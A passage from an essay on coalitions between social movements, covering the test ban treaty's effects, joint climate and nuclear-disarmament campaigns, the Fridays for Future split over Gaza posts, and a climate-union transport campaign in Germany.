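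The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the United States moved its testing underground and carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing. The campaign against testing had solved the environmental problem without stopping weapons development. Environmental rules for data centres could have a similar result if companies moved to sites with plenty of clean power and water and continued training the same models.

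More recent efforts have aimed to unite the two movements around a shared programme. The Nation's *When Talking About the Climate Crisis, We Can't Forget About Nuclear Weapons* argued in 2019 that activists on both issues were natural allies. It noted that Democratic presidential candidates had spent three minutes on nuclear weapons in three debates, while climate change had its own seven-hour television event. The article proposed a nuclear policy based on principles of the Green New Deal. That might have appealed to climate activists, but the Green New Deal name was already driving Republicans away.

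Massachusetts Peace Action's *The Twin Existential Threats* makes a fuller case for a joint campaign, arguing that climate change can cause conflicts between nuclear powers, that a nuclear war would wreck the climate, and that some banks finance both fossil fuels and weapons. The group asked supporters to back two measures in Congress that called on the president to sign the treaty banning nuclear weapons. One would also have moved money from those weapons to climate programmes.

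Congress passed neither measure, and the United States has not signed the treaty. Linking the two causes may not be the reason, since campaigns for nuclear disarmament alone have also failed to persuade the United States to sign. But the transfer of money made the proposal harder to support for anyone who wanted only disarmament or only more climate spending.

Fridays for Future, the youth climate movement that grew from Greta Thunberg's 2018 school strike, divided when part of it took up a second cause. In October 2023 its international social media account posted messages about the war in Gaza that accused Western media of spreading propaganda for Israel. The German branch, one of the largest, publicly distanced itself from the posts. Its leaders then had to use interviews about climate policy to explain their differences with Thunberg.

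The dispute damaged cooperation inside the movement, but most of the fall in attendance at its protests came earlier, mainly because of the pandemic and the end of the movement's novelty. The organisers counted about 1.4 million participants in Germany in September 2019 and about 250,000 in September 2023, a few weeks before the posts.

The German branch still worked with allies. In early 2024 it joined the trade union Verdi in a campaign for local public transport, in which climate activists supported striking bus and tram drivers. The activists wanted more people to leave their cars at home, the drivers wanted better working conditions, and both needed the government to spend more on transport. Drivers won new contracts in much of the country, but the government did not provide the much larger transport budget the activists wanted.
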